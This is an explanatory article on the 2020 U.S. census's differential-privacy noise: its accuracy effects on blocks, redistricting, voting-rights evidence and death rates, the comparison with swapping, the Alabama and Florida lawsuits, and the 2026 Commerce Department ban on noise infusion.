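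Exact figures weaken the privacy guarantee. Each one amounts to infinite privacy loss, but the U.S. Census Bureau's published privacy budget, rho, leaves them out. The Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* compares them to letters already filled in on a crossword. An exact state population gives an attacker very little to work with because it covers at least half a million people. Exact figures for single blocks would be more useful, although anyone can count the houses on a street. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the effects on redistricting, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

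### Three people and 300,000 people

Suppose the Bureau gives the same budget to the population counts of a block with 3 residents and a city with 300,000. One person can change either count by at most 1, so both need the same amount of noise. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2, as it does for a county, and that both draws happen to be +2.

The block's published population is 5, which is 67 percent too high. The city's is 300,002, which is less than a thousandth of one percent too high. The protection is the same in both cases because it depends on how many people the count may be off by, not on the percentage.

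In practice, the block's count would probably have a larger error even in absolute terms, because the Bureau allocated so little of the privacy budget to blocks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2023) reports that, in the test on 2010 data, the average error in total population was 4.9 people for blocks and 2.7 for places such as cities and towns. The Bureau advises users to combine blocks into larger areas.

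### Why small counts rose and large ones fell

Noise alone is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so a true count of 1 may become −1. Statisticians can use negative counts because positive and negative errors tend to cancel over many counts. But the Bureau's existing software made tables from a file with one record per person, and such a file can't represent a negative count. Abowd and Hawes note that the new system had to produce data this software could read.

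Removing the negative counts creates a bias. Suppose a cell's true count is 0 and it receives Laplace noise with an epsilon of 0.5. Half the draws are negative and become 0, while the positive ones average 2, so the average result is 1. A hundred empty cells would together gain about 100 people. If the total for the area is fixed, the larger counts have to fall by the same amount.

In the following example, one block has 96 residents and four others have one each. The noise happens to sum to zero, and the total must remain 100.

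| Block | True count | Noise | Noisy count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 0 | 96 | 95 |
| B | 1 | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | +3 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Raising C and E to zero adds three people. To restore the total with the smallest changes, the software subtracts one person from each of the other blocks. The four small blocks now have five residents in total instead of four, and the large block has lost one, although its noise was zero.

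The Bureau's test on 2010 data shows the same pattern across the country:

| True population of block | Average size of error | Median error | Range of the middle 95 percent of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | +2 | 0 to +11 |
| 1–9 | 3.3 | +1 | −5 to +12 |
| 10–99 | 4.8 | 0 | −12 to +13 |
| 100–999 | 9.2 | −5 | −30 to +13 |
| 1,000 or more | 27.1 | −26 | −71 to +7 |

The empty blocks in the table all have housing or group quarters. The software is not allowed to place anyone in a block that has neither. The changes also varied with diversity, as the least diverse fifth of block groups gained 1.7 people on average, while the most diverse fifth lost 2.9.

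These biases were worse in early versions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Postprocessing, Consistency, and the Challenges of Negative Numbers* acknowledges that the distortions from post-processing "significantly exceeded" those from the noise. The Bureau's main remedy was to process the data in several passes. At most levels, the software now sets each area's total population first and then fits the details to it, so thousands of nearly empty cells have less influence on the totals. In the least diverse fifth of tracts, this reduced the average gain from 0.34 people to 0.07.

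Post-processing also removed much of the random error. Blocks received 4 percent of the budget, and only 0.1 percent of that share went to their total populations, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about 89 people. Yet the adjusted totals were off by only about 5 people on average, because the software could use the much more accurate figures for block groups and the rule against negative counts. The unadjusted counts, which the Bureau later released, avoid the bias but are far less accurate for a single block.

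### Children without adults

In the published 2020 data, 392,921 blocks had people living in households but no occupied homes, which was 6.8 percent of all blocks with people in households. There were more households than people living in them on 220,954 blocks, and everyone was under 18 on 101,127. Each of these problems affected fewer than one block group in a thousand and almost no counties.

The noise made such errors possible, but post-processing made them look like real counts. A noisy table might give a block −1 adults and 2 children, which can't be a real count. If the block's total is fixed at 1, the closest table with no negative counts has no adults and one child, which looks like an exact record of a child living alone.

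The mismatches between people and homes have another cause. The software adjusted the tables about people and housing separately, and no rule required a block with people in households to have an occupied home. The Bureau could have combined the two before adding noise, but then a change to one household could have altered a count by as many people as a household can contain, which would have required much more noise. The Bureau accepted the inconsistencies and warned users not to calculate household sizes for small areas from these tables.

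Abowd and colleagues point out that the bias against large counts affects any method that can turn a zero into a positive number but never allows a negative one. They include swapping among these methods, so the bias is not unique to differential privacy.

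## Who set the noise level, and were the complaints about accuracy right?

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee decided which 2020 census figures would stay exact and how much noise went into the rest. Only senior career executives sat on it, according to *New DAS Phase*, a Census Bureau newsletter from early 2021. States, tribes, researchers and civil rights groups could comment on the committee's plans but had no vote. Their complaints still had a large effect, because the committee raised the privacy-loss budget in response. Many of the best-known complaints concern test files from before the last increase, and the final data are considerably more accurate than those files for most areas larger than a block.

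### How epsilon rose from 0.25 to 19.61

*Equitable differential privacy* recounts that in July 2018 the Bureau asked users for feedback on its planned statistics through a Federal Register notice. The committee set its first privacy budget, an epsilon of 0.25, for a rehearsal, the 2018 End-to-End Census Test. In its memorandum on the decision, the Census Bureau (2019) promised to warn users that the results might be too inaccurate for anything except testing systems and code.

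The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) gives the goal as the lowest epsilon that would support users' legitimate needs. This rule puts no upper limit on epsilon. Whenever users showed that they needed more accurate figures, the committee had a reason to raise epsilon, and nobody could show the harm from the extra privacy loss as concretely.

The Bureau produced demonstration files so that users could judge the noise. It ran its new system on the confidential 2010 records and published the results, which users could compare with the 2010 tables they already had. The first file came out in October 2019 with an epsilon of 6. The National Academies' *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020) describes a workshop where users heard a short version of the presentation that had led the committee to its settings.

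Users found serious distortions, many caused by post-processing. The Bureau released revised files in May, September and November 2020 but kept the budget at effectively the same level, so that any improvement had to come from the algorithm. Many users still found the errors in the November file unacceptable, and the Bureau replied that the fixed budget was now the cause. In April 2021, it released two files with different budgets. After another round of comments, the committee made its final decision on 8 June, and the Census Bureau (2021) announced it the next day.

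| Date | Use | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Test census | 0.25 |
| October 2019 | First demonstration file | 6 (4 for people, 2 for housing) |
| May to November 2020 | Three revised files | Effectively unchanged |
| April 2021 | Two files for comparison | 4.5 and 12.2 |
| June 2021 | Final redistricting data | 19.61 (17.14 for people, 2.47 for housing) |

The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) confirms the final values. They are not perfectly comparable with the earliest values because the Bureau switched to Gaussian noise in between. The value of 17.14 for people corresponds to the rho of 2.56 in the TopDown Algorithm.

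Most of the last increase went to total population and to race by ethnicity, in block groups and larger areas. Users had complained that the April files were less accurate for tribal areas than earlier files, so the Bureau changed how it grouped blocks. It also allocated more to occupancy rates and adjusted the post-processing to reduce the bias against diverse areas. It refused requests for nearly perfect block counts because it considered them incompatible with a working disclosure avoidance system.

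The Bureau had a separate accuracy target for redistricting, which concerned the largest racial or ethnic group in an area. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2024) cites the Bureau's own test, which found that the noise changed this group's share of the population by no more than five percentage points in 95 percent of block groups with 450 to 499 residents.

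Outsiders could not test the final settings before the committee adopted them. The Bureau published summary measures of their accuracy on 1 July and a full demonstration file on 12 August, two months after the decision.

### Why some researchers thought 19.61 was weak

Some privacy researchers worried instead that the final budget protected people too little. Under pure differential privacy, an epsilon of 0.25 would keep Alice from becoming more than 56 percent sure which of two equally likely answers Bob had given. With an epsilon of 17.14, the limit is above 99.9999 percent, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

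Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* that the last increase in epsilon alone, from 12.2 to 19.61, made the limit on how much an attacker's odds could change about 1,600 times looser. Researchers had been working with much smaller values. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues tested an early version of the system for *Census TopDown* with a combined epsilon of between 0.25 and 2 for all levels below the nation. The total kept growing after the redistricting data, because more detailed tables leaked more about the same people. *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data* gives an epsilon of about 29.2 for a March 2022 demonstration file of those tables.

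However, these figures describe the worst case for a person's entire record, and some facts had much stronger protection. Which block someone lives on within a block group affects only the block counts. These received 4 percent of the rho of 2.56, or about 0.1, which converts in the same way to an epsilon of about 3. The noise also made the Bureau's own attack on the most exposed people little better than guessing, but the large epsilon for the entire record offers little assurance about attacks that nobody has tried.

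### Could states still draw equal districts?

Electoral districts within a state must have nearly equal populations. More than half of the states draw congressional districts whose official census counts differ by at most one person. For state legislatures, courts generally accept a difference of up to 10 percent between the largest and smallest districts.

Kenny and colleagues used software to draw thousands of realistic district maps from a demonstration file, then measured the same districts with the published 2010 counts. This is a fair test for total population, because swapping had not changed any block's total. In Pennsylvania, they required congressional districts to be within 0.1 percent of equal population. Of 10,000 maps that met this limit in the file with an epsilon of 12.2, 9,915 exceeded it in the published counts. The researchers concluded that the noise made it impossible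 to follow the equal-population rule as courts then applied it.

Kenny and colleagues had sent a first draft to the Bureau during the comment period, and the Bureau changed its system partly in response to such comments. In a postscript, they repeated their tests with the final settings. The table gives the largest error, in people, for any existing congressional district in five of the states they studied.

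| State | Epsilon 4.5 | Epsilon 12.2 | Epsilon 19.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 865 | 483 | 163 |
| North Carolina | 1,659 | 680 | 319 |
| Pennsylvania | 3,996 | 2,164 | 122 |
| Utah | 1,303 | 363 | 42 |
| Washington | 3,128 | 2,099 | 200 |

A congressional district had roughly 700,000 residents, so an error of 319 people is less than 0.05 percent. The larger budget cannot explain all of the improvement, because cutting random errors to a tenth takes about 100 times as much rho, and the committee had only doubled or tripled it. Much of the gain must have come from changes to the post-processing and the division of the budget.

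State legislative districts are harder to balance because they are smaller. Cianfarani and Cohen examined 93 state legislative chambers using the final settings. They had software draw maps that kept every district within 5 percent of the ideal size, roughly equivalent to the courts' 10 percent. In half the chambers, at least 40 percent of these maps broke the limit when measured with the published counts.

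The Louisiana Senate shows how small errors can have this effect. An ideal district there has about 116,000 people, so the limit allows a district to be about 5,800 people too large or too small. The noise changes a district's population by much less, with a standard deviation of about 93 people. But the software spread the districts evenly over the permitted range, so a few were always very close to the limit. In Cianfarani and Cohen's simple model, each district has about a 0.6 percent chance of crossing the limit. With 39 districts, about 22 percent of maps will contain at least one that does, which is close to the 23.4 percent they found.

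A mapmaker can avoid the problem by leaving a margin. When Cianfarani and Cohen set the limit at 4.5 percent in the noisy data, none of 100,000 maps of the Louisiana Senate broke the 5 percent limit in the published counts. The same margin was enough in over half of the chambers, and a limit of 4 percent was enough in 90 percent of them. People who draw maps may need different margins than software does, because they follow more rules and may split voting precincts. Cianfarani and Cohen also measured the noise in districts that states adopted after 2010. The largest error was 2.14 percent, or 301 people, in a district of the Rhode Island House.

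Kenny and colleagues were right about congressional maps, because districts that must be equal to within one person leave no room for a margin of error. It is less clear that this practice was worth protecting, since people move. Between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the average deviation of congressional districts from equal size grew from 613 people to 137,974, about 19 percent of a district.

### Did the noise weaken voting-rights cases?

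Kenny and colleagues also found that errors in the April 2021 files tended to remove people from racially mixed precincts and add them to more uniform ones. They suspected this was partly because the Bureau had targeted accuracy for the largest group in each place, which helps less where several groups are of similar size. With the final settings, the bias was about half as large in precincts and nearly disappeared in congressional districts. In nearly 877,000 simulated Georgia House districts, Cianfarani and Cohen found almost no relationship between a district's racial mix and the error in its population.

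A minority group that challenges a map under the Voting Rights Act must use census data to show that voting is racially polarised and that a mapmaker could reasonably draw more districts in which the group is a majority.

Cohen, Duchin and colleagues tested how the noise affects evidence of racially polarised voting. Ballots are secret, so expert witnesses estimate each group's support for a candidate by fitting a line to the racial makeup and votes of each precinct. *Census TopDown* applies this method to a 2018 primary runoff for governor in Dallas County, Texas. When every precinct counted equally, the estimate of Hispanic support for Lupe Valdez typically varied by about two percentage points between runs of the noise. When precincts were weighted by number of votes, the estimate varied by about a tenth of a point and averaged 86.5 percent, compared with 86.6 percent without noise.

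The instability came from tiny precincts. Of the county's 827 precincts, 201 recorded fewer than ten votes on election day, and 99 recorded none. These precincts distorted the results even without privacy noise. When all precincts counted equally, support for Valdez appeared to be 7 points lower among white voters than among everyone else, but weighting the precincts widened the gap to 33 points. An expert who ignored the problem could therefore have missed strong polarisation.

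This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one county, and Cohen, Duchin and colleagues had to use reconstructed records and an early version of the algorithm. Their privacy budget was much tighter than the final one, so it added more noise, which in one respect makes the result stronger.

Cianfarani and Cohen found a more serious problem with counts of majority-minority districts. They drew maps of the Georgia House from the final demonstration file and counted the districts in which most adults were Black. In maps that ignored race, the count differed from the one based on published 2010 data 9 percent of the time. In maps designed to have as many majority-Black districts as possible, as plaintiffs' maps often are, it differed 66 percent of the time. On average, the noisy data showed about one majority-Black district too many.

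The errors were again small, and no district's Black majority changed by more than 196 people. But a map that maximises the number of majority-Black districts tends to give many of them very thin majorities, which a small error can erase. Plaintiffs can guard against this by drawing districts with slightly larger majorities, and some already do. The smallest majority in the plaintiffs' maps for *Allen v. Milligan*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about Alabama, was 256 people. Part of the discrepancy may also come from the swapping in the 2010 data, which altered race counts.

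Kenny and colleagues found an error in the other direction when they studied school board elections in East Ramapo, New York. They drew 10,000 maps. Of those with two majority-minority districts in the published data, 42 percent still appeared to have two in the file with an epsilon of 12.2, and only 20 percent did with the final settings. One possible reason is that the Bureau had accepted larger errors in single blocks to improve the figures for larger areas, and these school board districts were built from blocks.

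East Ramapo had no record of registered voters' race, so Kenny and colleagues predicted it from surnames and the makeup of each block. Cianfarani and Cohen think this step explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, because the noise affects the predictions first and then the count of districts. Even so, courts accept such predictions as evidence. The case is a reasonable warning about small local elections, but not about state legislatures.

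### Death rates and school funding

Researchers calculate a death rate by dividing the number of deaths by the number of residents. The death count comes from death records, so census noise affects only the population count. The demographers Mathew Hauer and Alexis Santos-Lozada warned that the noise would distort death rates for small groups.

*Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, a review of privacy rules for health data, compares county death rates calculated with traditional census figures and with differentially private ones. In McCulloch County, Texas, the rate for non-Hispanic Black residents was 24 percent lower with the traditional figures. In Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21 percent higher with the traditional figures. Because the number of deaths was the same in both calculations, the noise must have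 made the first population about 24 percent smaller and the second about 21 percent larger. Death rates for white residents in the two counties differed by less than half a percent.

These warnings date from the time of the early demonstration files, so their numbers are a poor guide to the final data. The final county totals are very accurate, with an average error of 0.31 percent even in counties with fewer than 1,000 people. But noise can still distort rates for small groups. If a group has 20 members and its count is off by 3, its death rate will be wrong by roughly 15 percent, and a health researcher comparing groups may mistake the error for a real difference.

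Many federal funding formulas use estimates that were uncertain before anyone added noise. Steed and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, simulated how errors in census-based figures affect education funding. They found that existing errors in the data misdirected much more money than a possible differentially private mechanism would, and that marginalised groups lost the most. Changes to the funding rules could reduce the harm from both kinds of error.

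Cui, Gong and colleagues criticised how this study estimated the existing errors, including its probability model, which they considered inconsistent, in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues called Cui and Gong's proposal a valuable improvement in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2023). The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain because nobody knows the true number of children in poverty, and the original study had to simulate values around the official estimates. The study also tested a hypothetical mechanism, not the 2020 census system, so it is better as evidence that noise can be a minor source of error than as a measurement of what the Bureau's noise cost any school.

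### Was swapping any more accurate?

Users who wanted to return to swapping assumed that it had done less damage. Secrecy around the method kept them from checking this for years, and *Memorandum 2019.25* warned that a "true" comparison between the demonstration files and the original 2010 data was impossible.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, found a way around the secrecy. In April 2023, the Bureau released the noisy counts for 2010 from before post-processing. These are very inaccurate, but their errors average zero and have a known variance, σ². Let Y be a published count from swapping or from a separate run of the 2020 system, and let N be the noisy count for the same area. The errors in Y and N are independent, so the average squared error of the published counts is

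average of (Y − N)² − σ²

The confidential true count does not appear in the formula. Kenny and colleagues could therefore estimate the accuracy of both methods without seeing it.

Kenny and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in counts of racial and ethnic groups. The typical error on a block was about 3 people with either method. Half of all inhabited blocks have 23 residents or fewer, so an error of that size can exceed the population of a small group. They warned users to be careful with small-area data from every census since 1990, not only the latest one.

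Swapping was clearly better for total population, which it left exact. The new system's average error of 4.9 people per block is close to the 5.5 that the Bureau attributes to people it missed or wrongly included. Other mistakes, such as putting a home in the wrong place, cause an average error of 1.5. By Kenny and colleagues' rough calculation, the noise raised the variance of block populations by about 75 percent. In larger areas, the noise makes up a much smaller share of the total error.

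Users also can't assume that the noise will cancel out when they combine areas. Kenny and colleagues compared two independent runs of the system and found that an area often had a similar error in both. The correlation was 0.6 for voting precincts, whereas purely random errors would have had a correlation close to zero. The remaining bias against racially mixed precincts and block groups was small, however, averaging one to three people.

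Swapping had biases too. In the largest cities and towns, it tended to overcount white people and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian people, and the new system did better there. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) reconstructs the swapping method from Census Bureau publications, court documents and interviews with employees. Its main finding is that the two methods can cause errors of about the same size but bias the figures in different directions. A change of method can therefore help some groups and harm others even if average accuracy stays the same.

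When the Bureau began planning for 2030, it compared ten methods of protecting block populations, including three kinds of swapping. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the committee again chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee. The 2026 ban has since superseded that decision.

### Why the noise caused such a shock

In 2022, danah boyd, who studies technology and society, and Jayshree Sarathy, a computer scientist, offered an explanation for why the reaction was so strong. Census figures had always contained errors, as the Bureau's statisticians knew, but the tables gave whole numbers with no margins of error. Users had long treated the figures as exact, and courts, states and researchers found it convenient to rely on them. When the Bureau announced that it would add noise and published the formula, users could no longer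 ignore the uncertainty, and they lost confidence in both the data and the Bureau. On this account, the dispute was partly about whether the census could keep its authority once everyone had to admit that it was inexact.

The history of redistricting supports them. After the 2010 census, each of Alabama's seven congressional districts had a census count of either 682,819 or 682,820 residents. No census is accurate enough to reliably detect a difference of one person between districts. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 census missed 3.3 percent of Black residents and 5 percent of Hispanic residents, and overcounted white residents by 0.7 percent. If the national rate applied to a congressional district with 210,000 Black residents, the census would have missed about 7,000 of them. In the districts that Kenny and colleagues examined, the largest error from noise was 319 people.

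But not all the complaints came from misplaced faith in the old figures. The 2020 system was the first to change the population totals of every kind of area smaller than a state, so users lost the unaltered totals that swapping had preserved. Some of the sharpest critics were statisticians who understood census error well. They objected to particular decisions, such as favouring census tracts over voting precincts, or the largest racial group over smaller ones.

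Treating published figures as exact is also useful because it gives everyone the same numbers to argue from. The Supreme Court has acknowledged that census data are "less than perfect" but has treated them as the only basis for a good-faith attempt to draw equal districts. Cianfarani and Cohen want to keep this convention. They argue that if the law required districts to be equal according to the confidential records, nobody outside the Bureau could check whether a map complied.

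## What did the lawsuits and the 2026 ban on noise settle?

In March 2021, Alabama sued the Department of Commerce, along with one of the state's congressmen and two voters, to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. The Bureau had not yet chosen its final noise level. Republican groups in Florida brought a second suit in 2025, four years after the Bureau released the noisy data. No judge in either case decided whether the noise was lawful. The Department of Commerce ended the practice itself in June 2026 with an internal order.

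### Alabama's case: no injury yet

Federal law entitles each state to "tabulations of population" for drawing its districts. Alabama argued that counts the Bureau had deliberately altered did not qualify. It also claimed the Bureau had skipped required procedures and violated the voters' constitutional rights. The plaintiffs relied on Section 209 of a 1997 spending law, which lets any "person aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method in the census sue before three judges and appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

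In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 29 June 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused to block the noise. The judges held that Alabama could not sue under Section 209 because Congress had not included states in its list of who counts as aggrieved. The list covers residents whose representation could change, members of Congress, and either house of Congress.

The law covered the congressman and the voters, but they had not shown an injury. The Bureau had not yet released the redistricting data, so nobody knew whether the noise would weaken their votes, strengthen them or make no difference. Alabama's own expert had found that counts of small populations tended to rise in the demonstration files, and the judges took this as a sign that noise might preserve some voters' influence. They also noted that the Bureau had raised epsilon three weeks earlier, so the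 final data would be more accurate than the files Alabama had complained about.

The complaint about procedure failed for a different reason. Here the judges accepted that the plaintiffs had alleged a concrete injury, but an emergency injunction requires urgency, and the plaintiffs had waited about 42 months after the Bureau first announced its plan and 27 months after it formally adopted it. They said they had learned the extent of the problem only in November 2020. The judges were unpersuaded because the plaintiffs had also argued that noise was illegal "no matter the epsilon", a claim they could have brought in 2017. Circuit Judge Newsom (2021), in a concurring *Memorandum Opinion*, added that the plaintiffs' account of their challenge had "morphed" during the case, seemingly to get around procedural obstacles.

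The judges expected that the congressman and the voters might return to court once the Bureau published the data, which it did on 12 August. Four weeks later, according to the American Redistricting Project, the court let the plaintiffs withdraw the case, so no court examined how the final noise affected Alabama's districts.

### Florida's case: 34 days late

America First Legal, a conservative group co-founded by the White House official Stephen Miller, brought the Florida suit in September 2025, as News From The States reported. Its clients were the College Republicans at the University of South Florida, the Young Republicans of Pinellas County and the two groups' presidents. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, joined the suit in November.

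The plaintiffs challenged differential privacy and group quarters imputation. The Bureau used imputation to estimate how many people lived in dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that had supplied no count. The plaintiffs blamed both methods for an undercount that they believed had cost Florida two House seats. They wanted a new 2020 census report without either method, and a ban on both for 2030.

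The noise could not have taken a seat from Florida, because the Bureau added none to the states' total populations. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a census consultant, made this point to Schneider in *Young Republicans challenge 2020 census results as part of wider GOP attack*. Noise might have harmed particular voters by making districts within Florida unequal, but that is a different injury and requires different evidence.

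In December 2025, less than six months before it banned noise, the Department of Commerce argued in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the plaintiffs' case had numerous jurisdictional defects.

On 3 February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the suit because it was filed too late (*Opinion & Order*, 2026). The three judges applied a four-year limit that began no later than 12 August 2021, when the Bureau released the redistricting data, so the plaintiffs had missed the deadline by 34 days. The judges said they were not deciding whether either method had contributed to an undercount, and they gave the plaintiffs two weeks to file a new complaint.

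One of the three, Judge Merryday, wrote separately that Congress had intended Section 209 mainly for challenges brought before a census takes place. He thought the Bureau's published plan for 2030 was probably already open to such a challenge. That view would have helped the plaintiffs' request to keep noise out of the next census, but they dropped the request. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) challenges only the 2020 census's use of imputation, in all its forms. A retirees' organisation and two students had joined the case to defend the census, and their lawyers pointed out in the *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that the new version "drops any challenge to Differential Privacy". The noise claim has been out of the case since 17 February 2026.

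The court dismissed the new complaint on 7 July, this time for good and over Merryday's dissent. The majority found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake that a federal court requires, because they had not shown that imputation caused Florida's undercount. The Bureau had imputed 3.6 percent of Florida's population, compared with 3.4 percent nationally, so removing the imputed people would have left Florida worse off relative to other states. The majority also doubted that a court could repair the harm after two elections and much redistricting, and held that the claims were still too late.

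### What is left for the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs appealed on 10 July 2026, and the case is now No. 26-205 at the Supreme Court. In their *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), Percival, Mills and Crossin ask whether Florida residents and a member of Congress have standing to challenge the 2020 methods, and whether the time limit for suing is four years or six. In *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the federal government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, ask the justices to uphold the dismissal. The justices were due to consider the case in private on 13 November, but the Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans, et al. v. Howard W. Lutnick* (2026) listed no decision as of 28 November.

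Neither question concerns noise, so the justices have no reason to rule on it. But if they decide the time limit is six years, someone else could sue over the 2020 noise until August 2027. That person would also need to show an injury that a court could still remedy.

Percival and colleagues argue that the lower court has made a lawful challenge nearly impossible, because a claim isn't ripe until the evidence arrives, and by then it is too late for any remedy. Merryday's dissent calls this "a legal and temporal trap". Alabama's defeat gives the argument some support. But opponents of noise had four years, beginning in August 2021, when the data were public and the deadline had not passed. Alabama's congressman and voters withdrew, although they were already in court when that period began.

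Whether Section 209 covers noise is also unclear. Percival and colleagues quote the law's definition of a statistical method, which refers to adding or subtracting counts "as a result of statistical inference". Imputation fits this definition because the Bureau infers from other records how many people probably live at an address. Noise changes counts too, but the Bureau infers nothing from a random draw. In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the use of imputation in the 2000 census, but it has not ruled on noise.

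### What the Department ordered

The order that banned noise is Department Administrative Order 216-26. The Secretary of Commerce signed it, and it took effect on 4 June 2026. It covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's gross domestic product, publish as a statistical product. The Department of Commerce sorted the methods into three categories and ranked them:

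1. **Coarsening** is the preferred method for every product.
2. **Suppression** is a last resort. The agencies may use it only if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.
3. **Noise infusion** is forbidden for every product.

The ranking applies regardless of how well each method would work in a given case. If a table is too revealing even after rounding and grouping, the Bureau can blank out cells or decide not to publish it, but it cannot add noise, even where a little noise would preserve more information than the blanks. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the order, which commits the Department to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance "for each statistical product". The directors of the two agencies must also work with the Department's lawyers to review the laws that apply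 to each product, but they cannot decide to use noise as a result of that review.

The Department issued the order under general statutes on how department heads run their departments and on the Commerce Secretary's control of the Department's bureaus and statistical work. The order did not cite Title 13, the census law, as a source of authority, though it acknowledged that Title 13's confidentiality rules still apply. It also cites a law that requires each statistical agency to adopt its own policies to ensure confidentiality and accuracy, "as enabled by the head of the parent agency". A critic could read those words as requiring the Department to let the agency choose its methods. The Department evidently thinks they allow it to choose for the agency. No court has tested either reading.

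The Department treated the ban as a matter of internal management, so it did not ask for public comment first. By contrast, the Census Bureau consulted users for almost three years before it settled on its noise level for 2020. The Bureau describes its own part in the ban as giving "technical guidance" to the Department. Users had to wait until August for an explanation of what the order meant for particular products.

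### The argument from accuracy and trust

The Department made accurate information a "primary objective" and declared any use of noise inconsistent with its policies. The Census Bureau said in August that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. The Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group founded by Russell Vought, also opposed noise for these reasons.

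There is a reasonable case for coarsening counts instead of adding noise. If the Bureau reports that a county has 30 residents in a broad age group, and has neither rounded nor altered the figure, readers can take it as the Bureau's actual count without knowing anything about variance. Readers can see that a range or a blank leaves something out, whereas a noisy count looks exact. Noise and post-processing also produced odd results, such as blocks where children appeared to live without adults. Coarsening would not create such results, although rounding can make totals disagree.

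The case is weaker where it relies on coarsening being accurate by definition, because rounding also changes numbers. If every final digit is equally common, rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 people on average. In the Bureau's test on 2010 data, the 2020 system's average error for the population of cities and towns was 2.7 people. Rounding has the advantage that the reader knows the true figure is within five of the published one, but the average errors are about the same size.

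Removing the noise would not make the census exact either, because no disclosure avoidance method can correct for the people the Bureau missed. Tables without noise may win back some of the trust the Bureau lost when it publicised its use of random errors, but this would be partly because they give readers less reason to think about the errors that remain.

### The argument that the public gets less data, less privacy or both

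Statisticians and privacy researchers who oppose the ban point out that many exact, detailed tables can together reveal the records behind them. Without noise, the Bureau can publish fewer or broader tables, keep the detail and accept more risk, or do some of each.

The loss of data could be severe. The Bureau's suppression rules from 1980 would have emptied key redistricting tables for most small areas. New rules need not be so strict, but the Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes, "especially for small geographic areas or population groups". Merging the smallest categories would barely affect the data for a large city, but a small tribe or a rural minority might then be counted only as "other".

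Keeping the detail would be risky, because the Bureau's own attack rebuilt the records on most blocks from the 2010 tables, even though those tables grouped most adults' ages. The 2010 tables came from swapped records, but the ban also covers swapping. If the Bureau published the same tables under the new rules, an attacker who rebuilt the records would get people's unaltered answers. Dwork's brewery example shows the same weakness in business data.

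In a compromise, the Bureau might drop enough detail to harm local users and still publish enough overlapping totals to allow a reconstruction attack.

The critics are right that the order removes the only permitted way to publish many detailed statistics with a known limit on the total leakage. It is less certain how much harm will follow. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, the Minnesota researchers who questioned the Bureau's attack, doubt that anyone would bother to mount a real one. Someone who shares their view could accept more exposure in return for exact local counts, but the Bureau cannot legally do so, because Title 13 forbids it to publish identifying data whether or not an attack is likely.

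### Effects so far

The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 census figures keep their noise and remain in use. The Census Bureau gave this account of its plans in August 2026:

| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Demonstration file in mid-2027, followed by public feedback |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change of methods, complete by 2029 |
| Other household surveys | Risk assessments and a search for new methods |
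| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Most other economic indicators | No change, because they already use suppression |
| Job statistics built from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the parties update them |

The American Community Survey is a large continuous survey that supplies much of the local information the census no longer collects, such as income and education. Its users face up to three years of changing methods, and the Bureau has not announced which tables will become less detailed or disappear. The figures may also still contain noise at first, because the Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain it, as long as it adds no more when making new products from them. Outside researchers working in its secure data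 centres may also still use noise in their own reports.

For 2030, the order overturned the policy committee's decision to use noise again. The demonstration file due in mid-2027 should be the first concrete evidence of how much detail the Bureau will sacrifice. Users will have more time to respond than they did for 2020, because the file will arrive almost three years before census day instead of about six months before. But they can influence only how the Bureau coarsens and suppresses data. If they find the tables too sparse, the Bureau cannot use noise instead unless the Department changes its order.

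### Who had the power to decide

As the Alabama judges noted, Congress gave its broad authority over the census to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Bureau assists the Secretary. Title 13 requires confidentiality but leaves the method open. The committee of senior career executives that set epsilon could therefore choose the noise level only as long as its superiors let it. Its years of testing and consultation improved the data but did not protect its decision from being reversed.

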